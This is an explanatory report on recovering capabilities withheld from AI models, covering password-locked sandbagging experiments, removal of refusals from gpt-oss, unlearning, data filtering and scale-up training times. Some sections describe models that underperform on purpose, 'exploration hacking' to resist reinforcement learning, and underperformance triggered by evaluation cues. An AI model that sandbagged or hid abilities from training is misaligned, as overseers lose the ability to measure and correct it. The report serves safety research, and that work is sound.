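Oak's result also shows why removal was easier than detection. The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so the single demonstration had improved the model in ordinary ways as well as undoing the lock. It also improved models that were hiding nothing. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, which kept the blue team wrongly suspicious of it. Several models reached nearly 100% at noughts and crosses because they could repeat the demonstration's winning moves against an opponent that always played the same way.

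To detect sandbagging, an auditor has to work out whether an improvement came from a hidden ability or from ordinary learning. Someone who only wants the ability back doesn't need to know, so it doesn't matter to them if the same method also improves a model that wasn't hiding anything. A developer that imposed the restraint itself has a further advantage over the blue team, because it knows which ability to look for.

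Training on a different task was less reliable. One demonstration from the science questions raised Cedar's score by 17 points on capture-the-flag and 41 on noughts and crosses. Oak had a single narrow lock, and training it on other tasks barely improved the hidden skill. Taylor and colleagues also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had restored hidden performance in some earlier studies. Here it did not help, and most scores fell. The researchers note that the earlier studies often used training examples closer to the tests. A narrow lock may therefore need a demonstration of exactly the skill it covers, which would be better prepared before an emergency.

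### Refusals removed and skills added in gpt-oss

Refusal training hides abilities in models that people use every day. Someone who has the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning on a small number of examples, in a small fraction of the time and money it took to train the model. Removing refusals doesn't guarantee that the model can answer, since it may have been refusing questions it couldn't have answered anyway.

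*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments done for OpenAI before the company published the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b. The researchers made one version without refusals, then trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and perhaps several million dollars for computing. That budget covers all the extra training, and the study does not list the cost of removing the refusals separately.

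The version without refusals declined almost no unsafe requests and kept its score on general science questions. The effect of removing refusals on biology scores depended on whether the released model had been refusing to answer. The released model scored zero on long-form questions about biological threats because it declined to answer them, so that score did not measure its knowledge. The final biology version scored above the human expert baseline on the same questions.

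The other biology tests in OpenAI's set contained mostly harmless questions, which the released model was already willing to answer. Removing refusals could add little there, so improvements had to come from the added training or from a web browser. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the overall gain in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. The model fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness.

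Cybersecurity is a cleaner case because gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tests, so any gain had to come from added training rather than from removing refusals. Scores on professional-level hacking exercises rose only slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model tested scored zero unless it received hints. The usual failures were general, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach, and they persisted after the specialised training. Other ways of improving the model's performance, including letting it choose among several possible next steps, added at most four percentage points.

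Wallace and colleagues compared these versions with o3, a stronger OpenAI model whose weights are not public. The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. On four more tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it roughly matched o3 on average. The cybersecurity version still scored below o3. So a developer that kept gpt-oss as a reserve could quickly recover what the model already knew, but a large amount of training would not reliably have made it as strong as o3.

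For the biology comparison, the company used a "helpful-only" version of o3. Like Anthropic, it already had a strong model without the usual refusals, so it would not have needed to train them away.

gpt-oss also had a restraint in its training data. OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous biology and roughly halved several biology-related datasets. To see whether this had mattered, Wallace and colleagues removed refusals from o4-mini, a model with similar general ability that had not had its biology data halved, and compared the two. gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. Halving the data had apparently held back little, and putting it back might likewise gain little.

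#### METR's review

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed OpenAI's method at the company's request. It made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI says it incorporated nine. METR counts eight as implemented, including five of the six urgent ones, and considers the sixth partly addressed. In response to the recommendations, OpenAI corrected a test that had been overstating performance and trained the model on material closer to that test, among other changes.

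The unresolved request was for clear criteria for a "High" rating, the level at which OpenAI considers a model able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance but did not share them. This weakens the comparison with o3, because a model that scores below o3 could still be quite capable. According to METR, o3 exceeded the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, even though OpenAI rated it below High.

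METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR says it removed a reference to an early draft at OpenAI's request, but that the approval process did not change its conclusions. The scope was also narrow. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could implement within 14 business days, and METR was not asked about actors with more resources than the assumed attacker, such as a biology company that retrains the model extensively. The results therefore describe what a capable group could add with limited effort, not the most that anyone could add.

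### Planted locks and natural ones

Researchers added all the restraints in these experiments, except the refusals in gpt-oss, shortly before trying to remove them. Such restraints may be unusually easy to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues had usually trained their strong models to excel at the task before restraining them, so the good behaviour may have remained easy to recover. An ability that a model has rarely had reason to use could be harder to unlock.

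They tested one part of this worry with very small models (18 million parameters) that learned to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. Some models learned the lock from the start of training, and others learned it only after they had learned to do the task properly. Unlocking a model to the same level took two to four times as much data when the lock had been there from the start, but the amounts were still small, and every model eventually unlocked. If the same ratio held for large models, unlocking might take four demonstrations instead of one, which would barely affect the time needed. However, results from 18-million-parameter models on a toy task are weak evidence that it would.

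Models sometimes underperform without having been deliberately trained to. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes models that do worse on tests when the surrounding text suggests that a good result will have consequences. On programming tasks, models stated in their written reasoning that they would underperform but then produced correct code. If the prompt causes the underperformance, changing it should restore performance without training, but a developer may not know which cue to remove.

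Taylor and colleagues say that a model that sandbagged for its own ends could be easier to deal with than theirs, because it might have to plan its underperformance in written reasoning that people can read, or harder, because it might adapt to attempts to restore its performance. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* argues that such a model should be hard to produce by accident. Training pushes a model towards whatever scores well on the developer's measurements, so sandbagging on a measured task should tend to disappear. The argument fails if the model can withhold its good answers during training.

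### Resistance to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model tries. In a common version, the model attempts the same problem several times, and the training program strengthens the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the scores are the same and no attempt is strengthened. A model could therefore go through a long training run without revealing its good answers if it never produced them, which researchers call exploration hacking.

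In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models that behave this way from Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. On a set of programming tasks, the model passed about 65% of the test cases when unlocked and about 20% with the lock active. Reinforcement learning raised the score of a weakly locked version to two or three times its starting level, but a strongly locked version's score stayed flat throughout training. On a different programming test, a strong lock held for more than 500 training steps, while a model that was only instructed to underperform recovered within 100. In one biology experiment, accuracy under the lock fell during training even though the training rewarded correct answers.

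Signs of this weakness had already appeared in the 2024 mathematics result. Those password-locked models imitated a bad mathematician, so they produced only a few correct answers to reward. The models in *Exploration Hacking* produced even fewer on their locked tasks, and reinforcement learning became ineffective.

Demonstrations avoided this problem because the model no longer had to find good answers itself. In the biology experiment, ten steps of fine-tuning on correct examples raised accuracy from 80% to 98%. The strongly locked programming model took about 100 steps. Its demonstrations came from a smaller, 4-billion-parameter model in the same family, and Jang and colleagues kept only the good ones. A weaker model's answers can evidently be enough if someone removes the mistakes. The Llama 7B demonstrations that had given Greenblatt and colleagues disappointing results were often wrong.

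A developer would have no reason to build this sort of resistance into a reserve, but it could appear on its own in a more capable model. Jang and colleagues found that current frontier models sometimes reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they have enough information about their training. They did not find that those models could keep it suppressed throughout a training run. Their own locked models were fairly easy to detect, since they reasoned openly about underperforming and other models could recognise the pattern from their outputs alone. Even so, a developer that relies on reinforcement learning should not take a flat training curve as proof that the ability is missing.

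### When nobody can show the right answer

Most of the fast recoveries depended on a correct demonstration. A frontier developer may have no stronger model to write one, and on the hardest problems people may do worse than the model could. Taylor and colleagues add that a demonstration from a different model might disrupt a reasoning model's thinking, and that for open-ended work such as research, a gold-standard example may be impossible to write.

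The remaining options are poor demonstrations and imperfect scoring. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested both on sandbagging models in mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. When the supervision was weak, neither fine-tuning on the demonstrations nor reinforcement learning on the scores was reliable alone, but combining them reliably restored performance. This fits the earlier results, since imperfect examples can get a model to start making serious attempts, which reinforcement learning can then improve.

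This result is encouraging for cases where a reserve is more capable than its holder. But the tasks were short and took a single step, as The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* points out. In a long programming or research project, a model could read the wrong data file or introduce a subtle logical error, and a supervisor might not notice. The method also works only if the model can't tell training from real use. Otherwise it could perform well during training and underperform afterwards.

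For that kind of work, a developer would need time to collect usable examples and build a way to score the results before it could start training. It would then have to judge answers that its own staff could not fully check.

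## Experiments on knowledge erased from a model or left out of its training data

A password lock or refusal training leaves an ability in a model's weights, so one good example can be enough to bring it out. Unlearning and data filtering, if they work, leave little or nothing about the subject in the weights, so a developer that wants the knowledge back has to teach it to the model. Researchers have trained models to measure how much data or computing this takes, mostly using harmless subjects such as medicine, Korean and arithmetic in place of dangerous ones.

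### Why erased knowledge comes back quickly

Unlearning starts from a trained model and two sets of examples, one of what the model should lose and one of what it should keep. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) compared three common methods. Gradient difference trains the model to get worse at predicting the unwanted text while staying good at predicting the rest. Maximum entropy trains the model to treat all possible next tokens as equally likely when it reads unwanted text. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's internal signals in a random direction when it reads such text.

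All three can make a model fail tests on the subject, but a little fine-tuning on that subject usually restores its performance. This could be because the knowledge never left the weights, or because a generally capable model learns any new subject quickly. Lee and colleagues designed an experiment that separates the two explanations.

Researchers trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second model, called the oracle, on the English half alone. Because the oracle was not trained on the Korean text, it is the kind of model unlearning is supposed to produce. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's predictions on both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable, and did the same with a third model that started from random weights.

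Finally, they fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the oracle learned it, while the copy that had started from random weights learned it about as fast as the oracle. The same thing happened in arithmetic, where the oracle had been trained on addition and subtraction but not multiplication or division.

Before the fine-tuning, all three models gave nearly the same outputs, so their behaviour can't explain the difference. General ability can't explain it either, since the oracle was just as good at English. The formerly bilingual model's weights probably still contained some of its knowledge of Korean. A model can therefore appear completely ignorant of a subject on every test and still learn it much faster than a model that never knew it.

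In *Deep Ignorance*, researchers used circuit-breaking to suppress biology knowledge in a model that had been trained on biology text. The suppression quickly wore off when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. General articles could hardly have taught the model specialised biology, so here too most of what came back must have been in the weights already.

A developer that kept the checkpoint from before the unlearning can use it instead of retraining the model to recover the knowledge. The effort needed for relearning matters to outsiders who have only the published weights, and to a developer that deleted the earlier checkpoint.

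### Copying a model without its hidden knowledge

Lee and colleagues applied unlearning to a model and then distilled it, training a new network of the same size from random weights to imitate it. The unlearned model no longer showed much Korean or multiplication, so the new network had little to learn them from. When later fine-tuned on the missing subject, the new network took much longer to learn it than the unlearned model did. In some cases it was about as slow as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

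How well distillation worked depended on how cleanly the first model had unlearned. In arithmetic, unlearning with maximum entropy left the first model with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. Unlearning with RMU left it with 62% and 6.8%, and distilling that model gave weaker protection.

Training a whole new network is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it:

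*damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise*

The setting α controls how much of the old weights is lost, from none at 0 to all at 1. The other setting, β, controls the size of the noise and mattered less. After the damage, the model was trained to imitate its undamaged version until it regained at least 95% of that version's performance on the tasks it was meant to keep, or had gone through the training data once.

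Models that were damaged more took longer to repair and relearned more slowly afterwards. For Korean, resistance to relearning grew roughly in proportion to the compute used, and even an α of 0.2 helped noticeably. For arithmetic, α had to reach about 0.55 before resistance improved much. At the strongest settings, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60–80% as much compute.

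Durable erasure therefore took far more computation than ordinary unlearning, which needs only a short round of fine-tuning. A company that already plans to distil a model can get much of the benefit with little extra computation by unlearning the subject first. But the results were less convincing when Lee and colleagues applied the method to a real model, Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2-2B, with a repair that used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. The model relearned biology and cybersecurity more slowly, but its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell by 4.88%, and other methods achieved a similar balance between slower relearning and lost general knowledge. The researchers think the repair was too short.

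A developer that keeps the original model after distillation still has the knowledge that the distilled model lacks. That knowledge may be more expensive to use, because companies usually distil into a smaller model and would have to run the larger original to get it.

### Models that never read the subject

Data filtering leaves no earlier checkpoint that contains the knowledge, because the model never learned it. *Deep Ignorance* describes the largest public test of how long such a gap in knowledge lasts. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, some on the full data and others on data without the biology text that could help someone cause a biological attack.

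Their filter had two stages. A simple program flagged any document containing at least two of 6,178 specialist terms, which came to 8.42% of the main training documents. A small language model then checked whether each flagged document was really about the unwanted subject. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and deleted every flagged document.

The full filter used less than 1% as many arithmetic operations as training did, but it ran for about a day and a half on 80 H100s, which is nearly a fifth of the training time in chip-days. A developer that kept its raw data but no separate copy of the removed part could run the filter again to find it, which would add to its preparation time in an emergency.

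The researchers tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Many of the questions could be answered correctly without knowing the biology. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. So the researchers made one version without the questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone, and a second version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On the first version, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the most strictly filtered model scored 35%. On the second, they scored 36% and 24%. The two models' average scores on general tests were almost the same.

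The researchers then fine-tuned the models on scientific papers about the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Models protected by circuit-breaking lost that protection early, while the filtered models were still substantially resistant at the end of the run. The researchers estimated that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia, which had undone circuit-breaking, did not raise the filtered models' scores.

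In one respect, the experiment probably understates how much training a filtered frontier model would need to learn the missing knowledge. The researchers stopped training when the unfiltered model passed 50% on the standard version of the test, so even that model knew little about the subject, and the filtered models were only about 8 to 12 percentage points behind it. An unfiltered frontier model would know much more, so a filtered one would have more to learn to match it.

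In another respect, a stronger attack may have been possible. *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that a different procedure might restore more, and that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run several thousand. The researchers expect good training text to be the scarcer resource. They used 24,453 papers that specialists had already selected for a project that cost more than $200,000, including its tests. A developer that filtered its own data has already collected the relevant text, although a strict filter also catches some text that is only loosely related.

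### What the 7,000-fold slowdown measures

A document filter has to keep or remove a whole page, even if only one paragraph is on the unwanted subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They wanted to remove medicine but keep the closely related subject of biology. Only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. Their document filter classed 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical.

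To label tokens, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal signals into features that people can describe. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, or if it activated one and was next to a medical token. They trained a small classifier on a sample labelled this way and used it to sort the whole training set. They then tried two kinds of filtering. In masking, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In removal, the researchers also replaced each medical token with a blank marker, so it never appeared in the input.

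The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest ones trained on filtered data scored around chance on two medical exams but were not noticeably worse at general science or the humanities. Their free-form answers were often fluent but wrong. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the model trained with masked tokens named bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

The best-known result is that token removal caused a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" on medicine in a 1.8-billion-parameter model, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. Rathi and Radford measured how well the filtered model predicted medical text and estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would have needed to do equally well. They then divided the filtered model's training compute by that amount to get the slowdown.

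Training a 1.8-billion-parameter model on the usual 20 tokens per parameter takes about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Dividing that by 7,000 gives about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, enough to train an unfiltered model with roughly 20 million parameters. So the filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model almost a hundred times smaller. This shows how little medicine it had absorbed from its filtered training, but not how much medical text or time it would need to catch up.

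Rathi and Radford measured relearning separately, by fine-tuning the models on articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, until they predicted such articles as well as the unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion parameters, a document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as a model treated with RMU, and a model trained with medical tokens removed needed 13 times as many. Relearning thus took about nine times as many tokens after token removal as after document filtering. Token removal had looked more than 200 times as strong as document filtering by the compute-slowdown measure.

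Filtering also leaves a model with some knowledge that relearning may build on. A simple classifier attached to the filtered models could tell medical tokens from others almost as well as one attached to the unfiltered model. The smallest token-filtered models were much worse at telling documents on neurology from documents on infectious disease, so they had apparently learned to recognize medical text without learning how fields of medicine differ. This partial knowledge may be one reason a filtered model learns a field faster than it would from scratch, though Rathi and Radford didn't test that.

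### Training against a subject from the start

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make relearning harder by combining filtering with something closer to unlearning. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training tokens. Then, after every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed text, to make the model worse at predicting it. They call this suppression during pretraining.

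The table gives the number of PubMed tokens, in millions, that models needed before they predicted medical articles as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
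| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, filtering alone kept the knowledge withheld until the model had trained on about 100,000 tokens, or roughly one book. With suppression, it took about twenty books. Suppression's advantage over filtering grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest, even though Glarou and Jaggi used a gentler setting for the largest model. Unlearning after pretraining showed no such trend.

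The extra protection did little harm outside medicine. The largest suppressed model was almost as good as the unfiltered one at predicting general text. It did worse than the unfiltered model on questions about biology, the nearest subject it was supposed to keep, but only slightly worse than the model with filtering alone.

The absolute amounts are still tiny. Relearning on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for a model of this size, or half a minute on one H100 at 40% utilisation. Those tokens amount to about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. Glarou and Jaggi point out that every model reached the target within the attacks they tried, and that the trend might not continue in larger models or with dangerous subjects.

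Glarou and Jaggi also found that a model's initial loss on suppressed material is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning it needs to recover. A training program keeps running averages of its recent corrections to the weights, and Glarou and Jaggi normally kept separate averages for ordinary training and for suppression. When the smallest model used one set for both, its loss on medical text was 11 above the unfiltered model's, compared with about 0.5 when the averages were separate. Yet it needed about the same number of tokens to recover, and most of the extra damage disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford saw something similar with RMU. Its initial loss was three times as high as token removal's, but it fell steeply almost at once.

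To estimate relearning time, a developer therefore has to train a copy of the restrained model and measure how quickly it improves. The developer can't estimate it from how badly the model does on tests before that training.

### Why filtering seems so much weaker in DETER

Filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* still resisted after 305 million tokens of training, while a filtered model in DETER caught up after 0.10 million, about 3,000 times fewer. The two studies used different subjects, filters and model sizes, but most of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what they measured.

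DETER counts a model as recovered once it predicts the next token of medical articles as well as the unfiltered model does. A model can improve a lot at this without learning much medicine, by picking up common terms, the layout of an abstract, and the way researchers report doses and sample sizes. *Deep Ignorance* tests for particular facts, and a model may have to train on many papers before it encounters the fact it needs.

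The target in DETER may also have been easy to reach. The unfiltered model had learned its medicine from educational web pages, while the filtered model was fine-tuned on PubMed articles and then tested on other PubMed articles. Some of its rapid improvement probably came from familiarity with that kind of writing. Glarou and Jaggi's longer runs suggest that predicting text and answering questions are different abilities. They continued fine-tuning the two largest models to 0.08% of pretraining, about 16 million tokens for the larger one. By then, the suppressed models had long since passed the target on PubMed text, but they were still worse at medical questions than the models with filtering alone.

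Test scores can also rise without any gain in knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* also trained filtered models on deliberately false biology documents to try to make them more resistant, but their scores often went up. The paper suggests that the models may have become familiar enough with the language of biology to guess better. Even so, test questions come closer to measuring what a developer would want in an emergency, which is a model that can use the knowledge. DETER's figures are better read as a lower bound on the relearning needed.

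Glarou and Jaggi applied unlearning (RMU) to a model that they had already filtered, so the table's 0.15 million tokens for unlearning measures both methods together. Filtering alone lasted 0.10 million tokens, so unlearning added 0.05 million. This is compatible with the other studies, which found unlearning alone much weaker than filtering. *Deep Ignorance* also tried the combination, with circuit-breaking instead of RMU, and reports at most a slight gain against fine-tuning, though a clearer one against some other attacks. Across these studies, unlearning gave little protection to an unfiltered model, and adding it to a filtered model gave somewhat more protection than filtering alone.

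### From tokens to hours

Fine-tuning a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens. One H100 at 40% utilisation would take just under nine hours. The fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two H200s, or 34 chip-hours, so the chips did useful work at about a quarter of the assumed rate.

The relearning run used about 0.055% as many tokens as the model's pretraining. If a developer had filtered a subject out of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about thirteen times the Llama 3 budget, and relearning took the same share of the training compute, it would take about 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is roughly an hour on the reference cluster of 200,000 chips, or nearly four hours at the efficiency of the original experiment.

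This is an extrapolation from the largest attack anyone tried on those models, which had not succeeded when it ended, so relearning may take more compute than estimated. The estimate also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the compute needed for relearning grows in proportion to pretraining compute. In DETER, filtered models of every size needed about 0.1 million tokens, even though the largest was pretrained on nine times as much text as the smallest. Rathi and Radford likewise found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to catch up. If the number of tokens stays the same and only the model grows, relearning takes much less compute than estimated.

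At the other extreme, a developer could restore all the data it had removed. The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* deleted 8.42% of the documents from the main part of training and 9.36% from a shorter final part. If the deleted documents were of average length, they contained about 47 billion tokens, or 8.5% of all training tokens.

| Assumption about relearning | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on the reference cluster |
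|---|---|---|
| 300 million tokens, whatever the size of the model | 4 × 10²¹ | under a minute |
| The same share of pretraining as the largest attack | 2.8 × 10²³ | about an hour |
| All the text that the strictest filter removed | 4.3 × 10²⁵ | about six days |

The first row assumes a model with 2 trillion parameters, the size that 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP can train at 20 tokens per parameter. The time in that row shows only that computing would not be the obstacle. The time in the last row depends on how much the filter removed. The most selective filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed only about 1% of the documents, and putting that much back would take about 18 hours. All these times could be longer if the developer had also suppressed the subject during pretraining. A twentyfold increase would turn the hour into most of a day, but that ratio was measured on text prediction in a much smaller model,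 so it is little more than a guess here.

The three filtering studies don't cover how long it takes to make a model ready for use after relearning. Their relearning experiments used models that had not gone through the later stages of training, in which a company teaches a model to follow instructions, use tools and work on long tasks. Training a finished product on billions of tokens of raw text may damage those abilities. If the developer instead adds the text at the pretrained checkpoint, it has to repeat the later stages, which for Beam included about four weeks of reinforcement learning. So relearning could take an hour, while making the whole model ready again takes weeks. A brief repair might be enough, but the developer would have to test that.

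### A developer that kept the removed text

Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could offer the public a filtered model and trusted users a fully capable one. It could make the second by training the missing subject back into the filtered model instead of starting from scratch. They think this would be fairly efficient for the developer but still quite expensive for an attacker.

Their evidence for the idea is indirect. In a set of models with up to 521 million parameters, they varied when filtering began during training. Filtering was around ten times less effective if the models read medical text for the first 40% of training. This shows that a model keeps much of what it reads early on, but not whether it can fill a gap with little training at the end. The PubMed fine-tuning is better evidence on that question, though it measured only text prediction.

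Keeping the removed text is still the obvious way to prepare. The developer then doesn't have to sort its data again under pressure, and it has an advantage over outsiders that doesn't depend on chips. But if the subject is dangerous, so is the archive, because the filter has gathered the most sensitive documents in one place. *Deep Ignorance* did not publish its removed text, even though that text was only a mild stand-in for hazardous material.

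A developer that has the archive may not have to train the model at all, because a model can use what it reads in its prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the abstract was in the prompt, both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well. Circuit-breaking prevented this, but no safeguard survived fine-tuning combined with text in the prompt.

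*Deep Ignorance* proposes that a company running its own model could connect it to a database of sensitive knowledge only for trusted users. The restraint would then be the limit on access to the database, and lifting it would take about as long as changing a setting, if the database and search tool were ready and tested.

But the researchers wrote the test questions so that a non-expert could answer them trivially with the abstract at hand. Passing shows that a model can find a stated fact, which is much less than an expert does when drawing on a whole field to solve a new problem. An expert also knows what to look for, whereas a model that has never read about a subject may not search for the right document, or may not recognise it. Supplying text in the prompt therefore replaces the missing knowledge quickly but only partly, and it probably works best where the answer is already written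 down.

### Facts and skills

The filtering studies mostly cover facts, which are comparatively easy to isolate. A specialised fact tends to appear in few documents, and a model that hasn't read any of them can rarely guess it. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that this is why filtering works better for a scientific subject than for toxic language. Models trained on less toxic text are not reliably harder to turn toxic, since producing toxic language takes no precise knowledge.

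General skills also seem harder to keep out. Rathi and Radford cite the early language model GPT-2, which learned some basic French from a few French phrases quoted in its English training documents. Halving several of the biology datasets for gpt-oss apparently weakened the model only a little. When a developer tries to filter out a broad skill, most of it may remain, and in that case the developer can bring it out without much relearning.

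The experiments by Lee and colleagues are the best evidence on skills that are missing from a model, because multiplication and Korean involve more than a list of facts. Here too, a model that once had the skill regained it quickly, and one that never had it took longer. The difference between hidden and absent abilities therefore seems to apply to skills as well as facts. The speeds probably don't hold for larger models or more complex skills, since these models were small and the arithmetic consisted of simple problems that a program could generate in any quantity.

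The skills a developer would most want in an emergency, such as breaking into a computer network or running a research project, may depend more on practice than on text. A model gets much of that practice through reinforcement learning. A developer that left both the text and the exercises out of training could restore the text from an archive of removed documents, but it would also need practice tasks, a way to score them, and time for the model to work through them. Even that may not be enough, since OpenAI's extra cybersecurity training barely raised gpt-oss's scores.

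## Training records: how long it takes to add scale

A developer that decided against training a larger model has to do that training run to get the missing capability, because it has no old checkpoint to load and no archive of removed text to add back. How long this takes depends mainly on how many chips the developer can use, and then on the work needed after pretraining to make the model reliable.

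### How long frontier runs take

OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked figures cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* An H100 is about three times as fast as an A100, so the reference cluster of 200,000 H100-class chips could do the same work in about four days.

Frontier runs have still become longer, because developers use the extra chips to train larger models. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, examined 38 frontier language models and found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, while training compute had grown about fivefold a year. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known run, though later runs may well have been larger. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI built its model Astra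 in its largest run ever, on more than 100,000 chips, but converting that count into FLOP would require knowing the type of chip and the length of the run.

Beyond a certain length, a developer does better to start later. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, concluded that large runs would probably last less than 14 to 15 months, because a run that started later could overtake a longer one by using better hardware and algorithms. Suppose a developer has a deadline *T* years away, starts training after *s* years, and can't upgrade once it has started. If progress makes each day of training more productive at a continuous rate *g*, the result of the run is proportional to

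*e^(gs) × (T − s)*

This is greatest when the run lasts 1/*g* years. Epoch AI more recently estimated that algorithms improve threefold a year and that hardware performance per dollar grows 1.35 times a year. Multiplying these gives a factor of 4.05 a year, so *g* is about 1.4 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch gives a range of 6 to 14 months and expects frontier runs to reach the limit around 2027.

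*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* disputes that past training runs fit this model. It also shows that the limit is 42.6 months if only hardware improvements count as progress. The nine-month figure therefore depends mostly on the estimated rate of algorithmic progress, which Epoch puts between twofold and sixfold a year.

### A tenfold gap

Suppose a developer stopped at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than the Llama 3 budget, and faces a rival that has used 5 × 10²⁶, as much as Grok 4. At fivefold growth a year, the frontier covers that distance in about 17 months. On the reference cluster, the larger run would take

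*5 × 10²⁶ FLOP ÷ 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second = 6.25 million seconds, or about 72 days*

With a tenth of the chips, it would take about two years. The developer normally can't subtract the compute it has already spent, because the larger model starts from new weights. At 20 tokens per parameter, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP trains a model with about 650 billion parameters, and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP trains one with about 2 trillion.

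Reinforcement learning comes next, and would add four weeks if it took as long as Beam's. Testing might add roughly 27 days, the time OpenAI took with Astra. OpenAI judged on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and released it on 3 September after further evaluations and work on safeguards. Adding both stages to the 72 days gives 127 days, or just over four months, if the developer's data, code and staff are ready on the first day.

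Both training figures could be too low. The earlier comparison with Beam suggested that pretraining might take three times as long as the reference throughput implies, or about seven months instead of 72 days. Beam's reinforcement learning also used about 2.2 times as many chip-days as its pretraining. At the same ratio, reinforcement learning here would take more than five months on the reference cluster instead of four weeks. But Beam activates few of its parameters for each token, so its pretraining took relatively little compute, and the ratio may not hold for a far larger model. A developer in an emergency could also stop the reinforcement learning early and accept a less skilled model. Four months is probably the fast case, and eight or nine months would not be surprising.

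A developer with a tenth of the chips should probably wait before it starts training. If methods improve threefold a year and its chips stay the same, it could wait eight and a half months, train for eleven, and have an equivalent model after about 19 months, instead of the 24 it would need if it started immediately. By then, a rival that kept to the fivefold annual trend would be using about 13 times as much compute as at the start. Such a developer could not unlock capability by adding scale during an emergency that lasts months.

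The best-equipped companies could train much faster. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a little faster than the older nine-month figure. At that rate, the largest site in autumn 2026 would have about six times the capacity of the reference cluster and could do the 72-day run in 12 days. That assumes one run could use the whole site at 40% utilisation, which nobody has publicly demonstrated.

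### When the chips are not free

A company that owns enough chips may be using them for something else. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000. Tying up about half the company's chips for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", he said, because it needs them to serve customers and run experiments. In an emergency the company might do so anyway, but it would have to cut off customers or stop other research.

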